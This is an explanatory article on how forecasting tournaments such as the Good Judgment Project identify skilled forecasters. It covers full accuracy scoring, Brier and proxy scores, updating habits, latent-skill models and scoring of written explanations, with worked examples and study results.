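# Full accuracy scoring: finding skilled forecasters sooner

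## Why does it take so long to tell a skilled forecaster from a lucky one?

*Full Accuracy Scoring Accelerates the Discovery of Skilled Forecasters* (Atanasov, Karger and Tetlock, 2023) proposed full accuracy scoring, a method of rating forecasters that aims to find the skilled ones sooner by using more of each person's forecasts. It applies to forecasting tournaments, in which many people give probabilities for the same events and the organisers rank them by accuracy. A typical question asked whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. Forecasters answer with a probability from 0% to 100%, and they can enter a new one, called an update, as often as they like until the question closes. A question reaches resolution when the organisers know the outcome and record it.

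Organisers want to identify skilled forecasters because a crowd's combined forecast improves when its accurate members get more weight. But a few good results are weak evidence of skill, since someone who said 90% and turned out to be right may have understood Italian politics or just guessed.

### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence on forecasting skill comes from tournaments that the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research wing of the US intelligence community, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based teams competed to give the most accurate probabilities on questions about world politics and economics. The winner was the Good Judgment Project, which Philip Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers launched in 2011. *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016) reports that the whole programme recruited more than 25,000 forecasters.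 The Good Judgment Project alone studied over a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers on more than 500 events, according to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019).

The project had four seasons, each lasting nine to ten months and including over 100 questions, according to *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020). At the end of a season, the project ranked its forecasters by accuracy, named the top 2% superforecasters, and put them in small teams together for the following season. The first season began with 2,246 participants, and 85 questions closed during it, according to *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014). Forecasters attempted 48 questions on average. The project then took the five best performers from each of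 twelve experimental groups and divided these 60 people into five teams of twelve.

Experts whom the project consulted disagreed about whether such a record meant anything. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) reports that some predicted the "lucky 'supers' will soon regress toward the mean", meaning that people who ranked high by luck would score like everyone else the next year. Others thought past performance was the best guide to future performance. In the second season the superforecasters beat all the other groups by a wide margin, and as a group they did not regress. Some individuals did, and AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* reports that roughly 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. The result favours skill, but the new teams also helped. In the project's randomised experiments,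 people forecast better in teams than alone.

### From a single forecast to a season's score

The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

Brier score = 2(p − y)²

where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. A forecast of 90% scores 0.02 if the event happens and 1.62 if it does not, so a confident mistake costs far more than a confident success gains. A forecast of 50% scores 0.5 either way.

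The Brier score is a proper scoring rule: forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A little algebra shows why. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports q. The expected score is

2[p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = 2(q − p)² + 2p(1 − p).

The term 2p(1 − p) comes from the uncertainty of the event, and the forecaster's report can't change it. The other term, 2(q − p)², is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. Reporting a q above or below p therefore makes the expected score worse.

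A prize for finishing near the top weakens this incentive. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments run by York's mathematics department. With a few games left, a player in second or third place does better to gamble on extreme forecasts than to report honest ones. While leading the first tournament, MacKay switched to more cautious probabilities for the last games to protect the lead. Superforecaster status also depended on finishing above a cut-off, so a forecaster just short of the top 2% had some reason to gamble. When such gambles succeed, the top rankings depend more on luck.

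Questions in the Good Judgment Project stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could update throughout. The project therefore used a mean daily Brier score. It took the forecast standing on each day, carried it forward until the forecaster made an update, scored every day against the eventual outcome and averaged:

mean daily Brier score = (1/D) × Σ 2(p_d − y)²

where p_d is the forecast standing on day d and D is the number of days scored. Suppose a forecaster says 60% for the first 50 days of a question, then 90% for the last 50, and the event happens. The early days score 0.32 each and the late days 0.02 each, for a mean of 0.17. The final forecast alone would have scored 0.02. Daily averaging thus already counts earlier forecasts as well as the last one, in proportion to how long each stood.

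Forecasting also gets easier as a question nears its end. Untrained people working alone in the first season had an average score of 0.44 on forecasts from a question's first week and 0.31 on those from its last week. If scoring began only when a person first answered, people could improve their scores by waiting. To prevent this, the tournament filled in the average score of the person's experimental group for the days before a first forecast and for any question the person skipped. A forecaster gained by answering only when they expected to beat that average. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues left the scores for skipped questions out of their analysis of skill.

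Some questions are harder than others. Even someone who knows the true probability expects a score of 0.5 on a 50–50 event but only 0.18 on an event with a 10% chance, so a person could climb the table by choosing easy questions. Researchers correct for this by standardising within each question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023), in *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction*, write the standardised score as

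standardised score = (person's mean daily score − group's average on that question) / standard deviation of the group's scores on that question.

If the group averages 0.60 on a hard question, with a standard deviation of 0.20, a mean daily score of 0.40 becomes −1, one standard deviation better than the group average. If the group averages 0.10 on an easy question, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a score of 0.12 becomes +0.4, slightly worse than average, even though 0.12 is a much better raw score than 0.40. The measure of skill is the average of a person's standardised scores over all the questions they answered.

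### How many questions it takes

None of these adjustments removes luck. Suppose two forecasters, A and B, predict a series of unrelated events, each with a true probability of 70%. A knows this and always says 0.7, while B doesn't and always says 0.5. A scores 0.18 when an event happens and 0.98 when it doesn't, for a long-run average of 0.7 × 0.18 + 0.3 × 0.98 = 0.42. B scores 0.5 every time, so A is better by an average of 0.08 per question.

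On any one question, A beats B by 0.32 if the event happens and loses by 0.48 if it does not. The standard deviation of that difference is about 0.37, more than four times the average gap of 0.08. Averaging over n independent questions reduces it to 0.37/√n, which is called the standard error. A common convention is to treat a difference as real only if it is at least two standard errors, and a gap of 0.08 meets that threshold after about 84 questions.

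After ten questions, B, the weaker forecaster, is ahead about 15% of the time and level with A another 20%. After 50 questions, B is still ahead about 5% of the time. Even 84 questions are often too few. At that point A's *expected* lead equals two standard errors, so the actual lead will be smaller than that in about half of all contests. A would need roughly 170 questions for an 80% chance of leading by at least two standard errors.

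The gap between A and B is also unusually large. If one forecaster knows the true probability p and another is always off by d, the number of questions needed to tell them apart is 16p(1 − p)/d². With p = 0.7 and d = 0.2, this gives 84. Halving the error to ten percentage points raises the number fourfold, to 336. Organisers most need to choose among the forecasters near the top of a tournament, who presumably differ by less than A and B do.

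Metaculus' *Comparing two forecasters in an ideal world* found a similar result in a simulation with more varied events. It compared a perfect forecaster, who always reported the true probability, with others whose forecasts contained random errors, and scored them all with a different proper rule, the logarithmic score. Over 50 questions, a forecaster who missed the true probability by 6.5 percentage points on average still beat the perfect one about 24% of the time. Even with 100 questions and a fairly large difference in skill, a standard statistical test detected the difference in fewer than half of the runs.

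Real questions are also correlated. One war or financial crisis can settle several of them at once, so a forecaster who guessed right about that event gets several good scores from one piece of luck. If the score gaps on every pair of questions had a correlation of just 0.01, 84 questions would carry only about as much information as 46 independent ones. Scoring a question on many days doesn't help much with this problem. A hundred daily scores on one question all depend on the same outcome, so a surprise on the last day makes all of them worse.

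That happened in the project's first season, on a question about whether a deadly confrontation involving government forces would take place in the South or East China Sea by the end of 2011. The best forecasters started near 20%, which matched the historical rate, and sensibly moved lower as the weeks passed. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams usually did better than untrained people working alone, but on this question their average Brier score was worse (1.44 against 1.31), for reasons that had little to do with judgement.

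Choosing from a large field makes this harder. If 1,000 people had the same skill, about 23 would still finish two or more standard errors better than average. That is close to the 2% of the field that the project promoted. Taking the top 2% will always produce a list of names, whether or not those people are more skilled than the rest.

The project's data nonetheless showed signs of skill well before 84 questions. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) followed 743 people who took part in both of the first two seasons. They picked out the 100 best and the 100 worst after 25 questions had closed, when people had attempted only 15 on average. Over later questions, across two years, the two groups stayed 0.54 standardised points apart. This is consistent with the arithmetic for A and B, because averaging over 100 people cancels much of the individual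 luck. An early ranking can therefore separate a good group from a bad one while putting many individuals in the wrong group. An organiser who wants to hire five people, or to give one person's forecast more weight, needs to know how skilled each individual is.

### Waiting for resolution

Scoring a forecaster also means waiting for questions to resolve, because the Brier score needs the outcome, y. In the project's first two seasons, questions stayed open for 2 to 418 days. A forecaster who answered 100 of them on the first morning would have had no score until the first one resolved. *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) calls this the cold start problem, because the best predictor of future accuracy is past accuracy, which isn't available at the start.

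Asking more questions does not always shorten the wait. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of forecasting the winning party in each of the 50 US states. All the states vote on the same day, so the organisers learn who was accurate too late to use the information. An intelligence agency hiring people for their forecasting ability cannot hold the job open until the outcomes of enough world events are known. A forecast of whether humans will have reached Mars by 2030 may not receive a Brier score for years.

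One way round the delay is to replace the outcome with something available immediately. A proxy score compares a forecast with the crowd's combined forecast, c:

proxy score = 2(p − c)²

The formula is the Brier score with c in place of y, so lower is still better. Witkowski and colleagues use 1 − (p − c)², which ranks forecasts in the same order but makes higher scores better. Their c is the average of everyone's forecasts, pushed away from 50% by a fixed formula that turns an average of 70% into about 84%. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho also use a variant, the expected Brier score, which is the Brier score a forecast would get on average if the crowd's probabilities were correct. It equals the squared distance between p and c plus an amount that depends only on c, so both versions rank people identically on any single question.

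If the crowd's forecast is 0.7, A's proxy score is 0 and B's is 0.08. The difference equals the long-run gap between them, and it appears on the first day of the first question, without the swings between +0.32 and −0.48. More generally, Witkowski and colleagues prove that a proxy score of this kind is proper if the crowd's forecast equals the true probability on average. The crowd can be wrong on individual questions, as long as its forecasts are not systematically too high or too low.

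That condition is hard to guarantee, and they expect any real crowd to be slightly biased. If the crowd says 0.5 when the truth is 0.7, B gets a perfect score of 0 and A gets 0.08. Anyone who can see the crowd's forecast can also copy it and get a perfect score without knowing anything about the question.

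## What does full accuracy scoring count, and how much sooner does it find skill?

An organiser who ranks people by their last forecast on each closed question ignores their earlier forecasts on those questions and all their forecasts on questions that are still open. That leaves out most of what people entered, and full accuracy scoring is meant to use more of it.

The mean daily Brier score already counts earlier forecasts, so full accuracy scoring must add something beyond scoring every update instead of only the last forecast, which is how people often describe it. The paper's conference abstract also cites the proxy scores of Witkowski and colleagues, which don't need an outcome. This suggests that the method also counts forecasts on questions that are still open, but the citation alone doesn't prove it.

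Atanasov and colleagues describe the method in a working paper. The account below is based on the paper's catalogue record and related research, not its text, so it gives no formula, description of the test or figure for the time saved. The worked examples are illustrations, not calculations from the paper.

A faster method would have to produce an equally good list of forecasters from fewer resolved questions than the usual method needs. For the usual method, Atanasov and Himmelstein advise an organiser with enough resources to start with thousands of forecasters, ask 100 or more questions that resolve within six to nine months, and then pick the top 2%. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, written by a participant in the Good Judgment Project, also says that it takes about 100 separate questions to tell consistent accuracy from lucky guesses.

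### What earlier forecasts add

Suppose a question runs for ten days and the event happens. Two forecasters finish at the same probability, but one starts moving toward it sooner.

| | Days 1–4 | Days 5–8 | Days 9–10 | Score of last forecast | Mean daily Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early mover | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.276 |
| Late mover | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.404 |

The two last forecasts score the same, but the early mover's daily average is better by 0.128. One question is still weak evidence. If the event had not happened, the early mover would have scored 0.916 and the late mover 0.724, so moving early would have looked like a mistake.

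If the true probability on days 5 to 8 was 0.7, the early mover gains 0.128 with probability 0.7 and loses 0.192 with probability 0.3. The average gain is 0.032 per question, with a standard deviation of about 0.147, so it reaches two standard errors after about 84 such questions. Forecasters A and B in the previous section needed the same number, because the early and late movers give the same forecasts as A and B on the four days when they differ.

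So daily scores can reveal a difference that scoring only people's last forecasts would miss, no matter how many questions they answered, but daily scores don't make that difference quick to detect.

### Using questions that are still open

Proxy scores could save more time. On a question where A says 0.7 and B says 0.5, A's lead is

2(0.5 − c)² − 2(0.7 − c)² = 0.8 × (c − 0.6),

where c is the crowd's forecast. This lead varies much less from question to question than one based on outcomes.

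Suppose the true probability is 0.7 and the crowd's errors are independent across questions, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of ten percentage points. A's lead then averages 0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.08. It reaches two standard errors after four questions instead of 84, and those four can be scored before they resolve.

A biased crowd can shrink or reverse A's expected lead. The lead halves if the crowd's forecasts average 0.65, and B is expected to lead if they average below 0.6. In that case, asking more questions makes the wrong ranking look more certain.

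On real data, the gain looks much smaller than needing four questions instead of 84. Witkowski and colleagues tested their proxy score on a large geopolitical tournament and found it competitive with ordinary proper scores when there were few questions, which is useful for an organiser who can't wait for outcomes. A method that combined both kinds of score could use outcomes where they exist and the crowd's forecasts elsewhere, relying less on the crowd as questions close.

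### Many updates, one outcome

Counting more forecasts can make the evidence look stronger than it is, because every daily score on a question depends on the same outcome.

Suppose that on each question A forecasts 0.7 and B forecasts 0.5 every day for ten days. An analyst who treated the days as separate results would expect A's lead to pass two standard errors after nine questions. The correct expected lead after nine questions is about two-thirds of one standard error.

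Scoring each forecast against the crowd's later forecast partly solves this problem. In the ten-day question, the true probability is 0.7 on days 5 to 8. If news on day 9 moves it to either 0.9 or 0.3, and the crowd follows exactly, the rise must have a probability of two-thirds for the average to stay at 0.7. Scored against the day-9 crowd, the early mover leads by 0.24 after a rise and trails by 0.24 after a fall. The average lead over days 5 to 8 is still 0.08, but its standard deviation is only about 0.23. About 32 questions would be enough, and the scores would be ready on day 9.

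This also helps with the dependence between days. If the crowd's forecast always equals the true probability, nobody can predict its next move from its earlier ones, so each stretch of a question brings some new evidence. Forecasters also gain less by copying, because a copier only matches the crowd's score, while someone who moves before the crowd does better. But real crowds may react slowly, in which case their later moves would partly repeat their earlier ones and add less evidence.

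### Activity and late entry

The simplest way to score every update is to average the scores of all the forecasts a person enters. On the ten-day question, the early mover entered three forecasts, whose scores average 0.233, and the late mover entered two, whose scores average 0.26. But if the late mover enters 0.9 another four times on the last two days, their average drops to 0.10 and they win. A daily average prevents this, because entering the same number again doesn't change any day's score.

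Daily averages don't solve the problem of late entry. Suppose a third forecaster makes no forecast on the ten-day question until day 9, then enters 0.9. Their score depends almost entirely on how the organiser fills in the first eight days.

| Treatment of the eight empty days | Third forecaster's score |
|---|---|
| Leave them out | 0.02 |
| Fill in the average score of the other two forecasters | 0.34 |
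| Fill in 0.5, the score for a forecast of 50% | 0.404 |
| Fill in 2, the worst possible score | 1.604 |

Leaving out the missing days makes the latecomer look far better than the other two. The Good Judgment Project instead filled in the group's average. This still puts the latecomer ahead of the late mover, who had an active forecast every day, because the latecomer gets part of the credit for the early mover's work. The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, a later IARPA programme, similarly filled in the median score of forecasters in the same experimental condition, according to *Hybrid Forecasting of Geopolitical Events* (2024).

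Filling in 0.5 treats a missing forecast as an admission of ignorance, and seems the fairest of these rules. Schuler, Murmann and Beisemann (2020), in *A Note on Improving the Measurement of the Quality of Forecasts*, proposed filling in 2 to encourage people to start early. That rule treats latecomers as if they had been certain and wrong until they joined.

The same note criticised the score on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. That score takes the gap between a person's Brier score and the median each day, adds up the gaps for the days the person had a forecast, and divides by all the days of the question. A day without a forecast therefore counts the same as a day with the median score. Lower scores are better. In the note's example, an event happens after two days. Someone who said 25% on both days gets +0.5, and someone who said 25% only on the second day gets +0.25. The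 note argues for the reverse order, since the second person had more information and still got it wrong. The existing order is defensible if the forecasts are meant to guide decisions, because the first person misled readers for longer.

Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, point out that the Good Judgment Open score is not proper. Any daily average can lose this property when a question closes as soon as the event happens. Imagine a ten-day question on an event that has a 10% chance of happening on the first day and no chance afterwards. If it happens, the first day's forecast makes up the entire score. If it doesn't, that forecast is one day in ten, and the forecaster can say 0% for the rest. The expected score is

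0.1 × 2(1 − q)² + 0.9 × 2q²/10,

where q is the first day's forecast. The best q is about 53%, although the forecaster believes 10%. Organisers can remove the incentive by always dividing by the planned ten days, even when the question closes early.

Whether to reward activity depends on what the ranking is for. *Challenges in evaluating forecaster performance* compares a brilliant forecaster who leaves after establishing a record with one who starts out poor but practises and becomes good and prolific. A forecasting site gets more from the prolific forecaster, but someone who wants the most accurate judgement should prefer the brilliant one. An organiser looking for talent could publish accuracy and participation as separate numbers.

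### How much each day should count

The mean daily Brier score gives every day the same weight. Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, argue that later days should count more. Information accumulates as a question runs, so a mistake near the end is harder to excuse. Their time-weighted Brier score is

time-weighted Brier score = Σ w_d × 2(p_d − y)² / Σ w_d,

where w_d is a weight that rises from day to day. In the linear version they recommend, day 1 has weight 1, day 2 has weight 2, and so on. A day without a forecast scores 0.5 on a yes-or-no question.

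The choice of weights can change how forecasters rank. Suppose an event happens after ten days. One person says 90% for the first five days and 50% for the last five, while another does the reverse. Equal weights give both a score of 0.26. Linear weights give 0.37 to the person who said 90% early and 0.15 to the person who said it late.

That may seem odd for a score meant to measure foresight, but Schuler and colleagues argue that someone who starts out accurate and then becomes less so was probably lucky at the start. They acknowledge that people often act on early forecasts, but argue that lucky forecasts will not keep leading to good decisions. Their argument is weaker for judging a single question, because the forecaster may have responded sensibly to misleading news.

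The researchers tested the scores in a simulation with 200 forecasters and ten questions lasting 90 days each. They set each simulated forecaster's true ability, so they could check how closely each score tracked it. Every score that took timing into account did better on average than a Brier score that left out the empty days. The timing-based scores differed little on average, but linear weights gave steadier results from run to run than equal weights did.

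The simulation assumed that better forecasters also start earlier and update more. When the researchers removed those links, linear weighting lost its advantage, even over the score that ignored empty days. Much of the benefit therefore came from treating an early start as a sign of skill, which helps only where the two go together.

They then applied the scores to 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions from the four years of the Good Judgment Project. The linear score and an equally weighted score that also filled empty days with 0.5 were almost interchangeable, with a regression coefficient of 0.99 (1 would mean that they moved together one for one). The coefficients linking the score that left out empty days to the others were only 0.63 to 0.69. This suggests that the treatment of empty days matters much more than the exact weights.

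The real-data evidence for linear weights comes mainly from superforecasters. Members of superforecaster teams had better scores on every measure, with membership coefficients of −0.85 on the linear score, −0.73 on the mean daily Brier score and −0.56 on the score that left out empty days. (Lower scores are better, so a more negative coefficient means a bigger advantage.) The test is somewhat circular, because the project had chosen these people for their earlier Brier scores and then put them in elite teams. A score could also favour them because they were more active. The analysis used the same data throughout and did not test whether early rankings predicted accuracy on later questions, so it can't show that time weighting finds talent sooner.

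The choice of scoring rule can change the findings a lot. When the researchers left out empty days, probability training and ordinary teamwork were associated with slightly better scores, in line with the project's earlier findings. Those links disappeared on all the scores that took timing into account. Schuler and colleagues suggest that training and team meetings take time, so people who go through them may enter their forecasts later.

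## How does it compare with other early signs of skill?

Organisers who can't wait for enough questions to resolve can check how often forecasters update, give them reasoning tests or read their explanations, as well as looking at scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein reviewed more than 40 such measures and sorted them into five families: accuracy on resolved questions, agreement with the crowd, behaviour on the forecasting site, disposition (intelligence, thinking style and personality) and expertise.

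The studies they reviewed used different people, questions and definitions of accuracy, so their results are hard to compare. The two researchers therefore recalculated many of the measures on one dataset of 515 Good Judgment Project members, who worked alone and answered 113 questions on average. They split each person's questions at random into two halves, measured the signs on one half and correlated them with standardised Brier scores on the other. In the table, a positive number means that people who showed more of the sign tended to be more accurate. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship, and 0 would mean none.

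| Family | Sign | Correlation with accuracy on other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Better standardised Brier score | 0.74 |
| Accuracy | Higher score from a latent-skill model | 0.22 |
| Crowd | Better proxy score, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Crowd | Better proxy score, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Behaviour | Smaller updates | 0.45 |
| Behaviour | More frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Behaviour | More extreme first forecasts | 0.15 |
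| Behaviour | More questions answered | −0.25 |
| Disposition | Higher intelligence test scores | 0.27 |
| Disposition | More open-minded thinking (self-reported) | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Better political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Expertise | Advanced degree | −0.01 |
| Expertise | Higher self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

If the measures follow bell curves, the top tenth of forecasters by past accuracy should beat the average on new questions by about 1.3 standard deviations. The top tenth by the proxy score of their first forecasts should beat it by about 0.9, and the top tenth by intelligence by about 0.5.

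The figure for past accuracy is probably too optimistic for an organiser choosing people for next year. A random split puts related questions in both halves, so the same lucky guess can improve both scores. From one season to the next, the project's accuracy rankings correlated at only 0.37 and 0.44.

Some well-known signs of skill were poor predictors of accuracy. In the Good Judgment Project, the fox–hedgehog questionnaire had no significant relationship with accuracy. Tetlock's earlier research on political experts had found that "foxes", who draw on many perspectives, gave better-calibrated probabilities than "hedgehogs", who see the world through one big idea.

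### Agreement with the crowd

Proxy scores had the highest correlation of any sign that can be measured without outcomes. Witkowski and colleagues had earlier compared them with outcome-based scores, using forecasts from the first seven days of questions in the project's third season. For each of 210 pairs of forecasters who had at least 60 questions in common, they used between one and 30 questions to pick the better forecaster, once with proxy scores and once with outcomes. They checked both choices against the pair's actual accuracy on 30 other questions.

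With up to four questions, proxy scores agreed with the check slightly more often than outcomes did. Beyond four, agreement rose faster for outcomes. With 30 questions, outcomes agreed with the check 71% of the time and proxy scores 65%.

The check itself depends partly on luck. If a set of 30 outcomes identifies the better forecaster with probability c, two such sets agree when both are right or both are wrong:

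c² + (1 − c)² = 0.71,

which gives c = 0.82. The same reasoning implies that 30 proxy scores identify the better forecaster about 73% of the time. An organiser can therefore have an answer that is right 73% of the time after a week, or wait, often for months, for one that is right 82% of the time.

Proxy scores help with so few questions because, as in the earlier example of A and B, a good crowd forecast is less noisy than a single outcome. A preprint, *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds*, uses a simulation to show that in some conditions forecasters can be judged more reliably against the crowd's forecast than against the outcome. It also reports a study in which 894 people made their own forecasts and predicted what others would say. In that study, measures that compared people with their peers captured ability more efficiently than outcome-based scores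 did.

In the test by Witkowski and colleagues, proxy scores may have fallen behind after four questions because the crowd was consistently biased, and adding questions doesn't correct that bias. How long their advantage lasts elsewhere will depend on the crowd.

### Being right when the crowd is wrong

Suppose the crowd gives an event a 20% chance, but a better-informed forecaster correctly says 60%. This forecaster gets a proxy score of 0.32, while someone who copies the crowd gets a perfect 0. Scored against outcomes, their expected Brier scores would be 0.48 for the informed forecaster and 0.80 for the copier. The proxy score therefore puts the informed forecaster 0.32 behind the copier, when they should be 0.32 ahead.

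The reply about noise doesn't apply here, because the yardstick is wrong even though it is precise. Scoring against outcomes would eventually show the informed forecaster's skill, but the expected lead would take about 24 such questions to reach two standard errors. Atanasov and Himmelstein accept that proxy scores may miss accurate people with unusual views. They think the scores may work best for choosing a small group whose combined forecast is as good as a larger crowd's.

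The correlations above provide little evidence about the effects of copying, because the 515 forecasters could not see other people's forecasts and, since the project ranked them by outcomes, had no reason to copy them. If organisers displayed the crowd's forecast and promoted people for matching it, proxy scores could become much less informative. Forecasters could even agree to say 50% on everything, which would give them all perfect scores. Witkowski and colleagues acknowledge that dishonest strategies of this kind can be stable, and describe the evidence on whether they cause trouble in practice as mixed.

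Organisers can make copying harder by hiding the crowd's forecast until people have answered, or by scoring people against a later crowd forecast. They can also take the crowd forecast from a separate group with a good record.

Once outcomes are known, a contribution score can reward useful dissent by comparing the crowd's accuracy with and without each person. If 19 people say 20%, one says 60% and the event happens, the average of all 20 forecasts is 22%, which scores 1.22. Without the dissenter, the crowd would have scored 1.28, so the dissenter gets credit for an improvement of 0.06.

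### Updating habits

Atanasov and colleagues tested whether how often and how much forecasters update can identify skill, using data from the project's four seasons, which produced over 400,000 forecasts. The 515 forecasters entered an average of two forecasts per question, and their typical update was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters entered an average of 5.1 forecasts per question, and their typical update was 11 points.

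The researchers measured how often people updated by counting the different forecasts each person entered on a question, and how much they updated by averaging the size of the changes. Someone who goes from 25% to 45% and then to 9% has entered three forecasts and moved by 28 points on average. Both habits were very stable. When each person's questions were randomly split in half, the correlation between the halves was 0.98 for frequency and 0.79 for size, compared with 0.75 for the Brier score.

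The researchers then divided people at the median for update frequency and for update size, and compared their accuracy on other questions. Those who made small, frequent updates had an average Brier score of 0.29, and those who made large, infrequent ones had 0.43. The two mixed groups scored 0.37 and 0.39.

Making small updates and updating often seem to reflect different strengths. People who made small updates had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. People who updated often started out no better than anyone else, but their last forecasts were better.

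Small updates are a sign of skill, but making updates smaller doesn't improve accuracy. When the researchers recalculated the forecasts with every update 30% smaller, the Brier scores of people's last forecasts worsened by up to 4%. An organiser who openly rewarded small, frequent updates would also encourage people to enter pointless ones.

Among superforecasters, update frequency was no longer significantly related to accuracy, so it may be of little use for choosing among the very best. Small updates may also be a poor sign of skill in fields where news arrives in big jumps, such as clinical trials.

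### Models of latent skill

A standardised Brier score adjusts for a question's difficulty but treats every question as equally informative about skill. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, drops that assumption. A very easy sum can't distinguish a good mathematician from an excellent one, and some forecasting questions likewise reveal more about skill than others. One version for forecasting is

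accuracy = b₀ + (b₁ − b₀)e^(−b₂t) + λθ + error,

where accuracy is a transformed Brier score (higher is better) and t is the time left before resolution. The expected accuracy of an average forecaster rises from b₀ when resolution is far away to b₁ just before it, at a speed set by b₂. The forecaster's skill is θ, and λ is how strongly the question separates skilled people from unskilled ones. The model therefore gives less credit for an accurate forecast on the last day, when most people are accurate.

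One team in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition tried this model on 326 volunteers. After 80 questions had resolved, the team used the skill estimates, together with people's activity, test results and demographic details, to predict accuracy on the other 108 questions. The predictions explained 57% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. The figure was 34% when a simple standardised average replaced the model's estimates. A simpler statistical model that adjusted only for the question and the timing reached 41%. It did about as well as the full model in a further test on new questions, so much of the benefit may come from adjusting for when people forecast.

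The same team found that once 20 questions had resolved, past performance predicted later accuracy better than intelligence and the other personal traits did. Among the volunteers, though, the number of forecasts a person had made predicted later accuracy better than their estimated skill did until about 40 questions had resolved.

The model looked much less useful in Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis of the Good Judgment Project. Its skill estimates were very stable, with a correlation of 0.89 between halves of the questions, but their correlation with accuracy was only 0.22. They correlated at 0.60 with how extreme people's first forecasts were, so they may have measured confidence as much as skill. The review suggests that these models work best when most forecasters answer most questions. The two projects also measured accuracy differently, so neither result disproves the other.

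### Written explanations

Many forecasters in the Good Judgment Project explained their forecasts in writing. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (Karvetski, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the language model GPT-4o to check 55,463 of these explanations for 60 patterns of reasoning. The researchers expected some patterns, such as using statistics from past cases, to go with better accuracy, and others, such as oversimplification, to go with worse accuracy. They then fitted a formula that combined the pattern scores into one number. A forecaster's average on this number over a season had a correlation of 0.51 with their accuracy.

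GPT-4o's training data may have included the outcomes of questions from 2011 to 2015, so the researchers applied the same formula to a newer experiment. Its questions resolved in 2025, after the training data ended. Among 2,221 forecasters, the correlation was 0.46.

The score is better at finding weak forecasters than excellent ones. The researchers divided the project's forecasters into nine equal groups by explanation score. Average accuracy rose by 0.24 standardised points from the lowest group to the third lowest, but by only 0.08 from the third highest to the highest. The score could help an organiser narrow a large field, but would be less useful for picking the top 2%.

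Karvetski and colleagues also compared several signs on the same 990 forecasters. Accuracy in the previous season had the highest correlation with accuracy in the current one, at 0.70. Update size came next at 0.57, followed by explanation scores at 0.55 and the number of forecasts per question at 0.52. The comparison somewhat favours the last three signs, because they were measured in the same season as the accuracy they were compared with.

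The correlation for update size was 0.45 in Atanasov and Himmelstein's analysis and 0.57 here, although both used data from the same project. The newer study also gave people credit for answering more questions. Differences like these make it unsafe to rank methods, including full accuracy scoring, by correlations from separate studies.

### Combining the signs with full accuracy scoring

The signs become available at different times, so an organiser could use several of them in turn.

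| Sign | When it is available | Possible use alongside full accuracy scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence tests | Before the first forecast | A starting estimate that counts for less as scores arrive |
| Written explanations | With the first forecast, if a formula fitted on earlier resolved questions exists | Screening out weak forecasters |
| Proxy scores | Once several people have answered a question | Scoring open questions, if the method doesn't already do so |
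| Updating habits | After people have had time to update | Extra evidence while few questions have resolved |
| Latent-skill models | After questions resolve | Adjusting scores for timing and for how informative each question is |

Atanasov and Himmelstein tested which signs add information beyond the others, using a type of regression that drops predictors adding too little. Without any outcomes, proxy scores for first forecasts carried the most weight. Updating habits and the extremity of first forecasts also helped, while intelligence added very little and expertise nothing. Extremity may have helped because the crowd's forecast was too cautious, in which case the best forecasters would be close to the crowd but somewhat bolder.

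The researchers then added people's accuracy on one half of their questions as a predictor of their accuracy on the other half. Past accuracy helped, but proxy scores on the second half still improved the predictions. This supports using outcomes from closed questions together with crowd comparisons on open ones.

Adding all the signs together would count some evidence twice. People with good proxy scores also tended to make small updates (a correlation of about 0.6), and daily scores already reward useful updates. An organiser would need to estimate the signs' weights together, using forecasters whose later accuracy is known.

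## How do forecasting organisations choose people, and do they use this method?

Finding accurate people early is useful only if a crowd of them forecasts better than a larger, less selective one. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd Prediction Systems*, tested this with data from the fourth season of the Good Judgment Project. That season, 139 superforecasters entered probabilities in ten teams, and another 122 traded in a prediction market. Traders used play money to buy and sell contracts worth $100 if an event happened and nothing if it didn't, so a price of $30 meant a probability of about 30%. Two larger crowds of other forecasters used the same two systems, and all four crowds forecast the same 136 questions.

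| System | Brier score of larger crowd | Brier score of superforecasters | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction market | 0.215 (404 people) | 0.173 (122 people) | 20% |
| Teams | 0.203 (430 people) | 0.156 (139 people) | 23% |

Across both systems, the superforecasters' scores were 21% better. The difference between teams and markets was small enough to be chance.

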